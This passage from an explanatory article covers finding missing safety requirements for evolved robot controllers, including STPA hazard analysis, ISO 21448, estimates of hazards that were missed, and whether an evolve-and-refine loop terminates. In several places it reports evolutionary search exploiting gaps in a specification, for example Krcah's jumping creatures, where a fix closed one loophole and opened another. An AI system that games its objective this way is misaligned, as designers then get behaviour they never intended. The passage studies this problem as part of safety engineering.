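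The regulator in these experiments wrote rules about speed, turning and obstacles, which are familiar concerns for anything that drives. The procedure measures how well a controller obeys such rules, but the regulator has to think of them.

### Structured hazard analysis

Safety engineers have methods that help people think of more requirements. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, a team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury or damage. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls the machine and through which commands. For each command, the team asks in what circumstances it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too short or too long. Finally, the team looks for ways each dangerous case could arise.

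For the delivery robot's "stop" command, the questions might produce this list:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller omits it | The robot drives on when someone steps out of a doorway | Stay 0.5 m from people |
| The controller gives it where stopping does harm | The robot halts in front of a fire door | Never stop within 1 m of a fire door |
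| The timing is wrong | The robot brakes late and hard, and the soup spills | Limit how quickly speed may change |
| The stop is too short | The robot sets off while someone is lifting the parcel | Stand still until the parcel has been gone for two seconds |

The analysis suits evolved controllers because it deals with commands and surroundings, which are the same for every controller the search may produce. The question in the second row is useful because designers tend to assume stopping is safe. But it doesn't mention fire doors, and a team that has never seen the building may not think of them. If the initial list of losses leaves out privacy, the team also has no reason to ask what the robot's microphone records as the robot passes an open office.

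The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though no part has failed, for example because a sensor performs poorly in low sun or because the specification is incomplete. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce known hazards by changing the design, and search for unknown ones through analysis, varied simulation and long road trials. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

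Long trials can reveal things that nobody imagined, but they may take months. Suppose reflections from a polished floor blind the delivery robot once in 10,000 deliveries. The robot would have to make about 30,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing this happen, which takes 150 days at 200 a day. A simulator won't shorten this if it doesn't model reflections from the floor.

It is hard to measure what share of hazards any such method catches, because there is no complete list to compare with. Comparing two methods shows which one found more, but both may have missed most of the hazards. Two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that its 15 are about half of the total, so there are about 30. The teams found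 25 different hazards between them, which leaves about five that neither found. This assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to miss the obscure ones, so five is probably too low.

### Does the search for requirements come to an end?

Evolution can help find missing requirements because it produces behaviour that no demonstrator would show. A designer can evolve controllers against the current formula, watch the best ones, add a requirement that rules out anything objectionable, and repeat. If this loop stopped turning up new problems because none remained, the designer could trust the final formula.

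Roy and Huang prove that such a loop must end if the propositions are fixed, the size of formulas is limited and the person never misjudges a run, because each objection then eliminates at least one of finitely many candidate formulas. But their program constructs a run that separates two candidates, whereas an evolutionary search produces whatever scores well. The loop could therefore stop too early if exploiting the formula's remaining mistakes doesn't raise fitness. A designer could counter this by running some searches that reward a controller for satisfying one candidate formula and violating another.

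The guarantee no longer holds when the missing requirement involves a new signal. Adding the tray's tilt to the simulator, for example, enlarges the set of possible formulas, and there is no known limit to how many signals a complete specification would need.

The experimental results are only somewhat encouraging. ILCL comes closest to the loop, since it alternates between improving formulas and training controllers. This alternation converges in theory, but Cho and colleagues report that it often ends with a suboptimal formula because of limited rounds and instability. They therefore keep all the formulas and choose the one whose controller acts most like the demonstrators. ROVER's published results cover one round, with the same rules before and after. A correction can also go wrong, as when Peter Krcah evolved jumping creatures and his second definition of a jump closed one loophole but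 opened another.

A designer can use the rate of new discoveries to decide when to stop looking. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to judge how many species a survey has missed, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If four kinds of problem have each appeared once in 200 runs, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 2%. This estimate holds only while the runs come from the same source, and each new requirement changes which controllers survive, so the designer has to restart the count after every revision. The count also includes only problems that somebody recognised.
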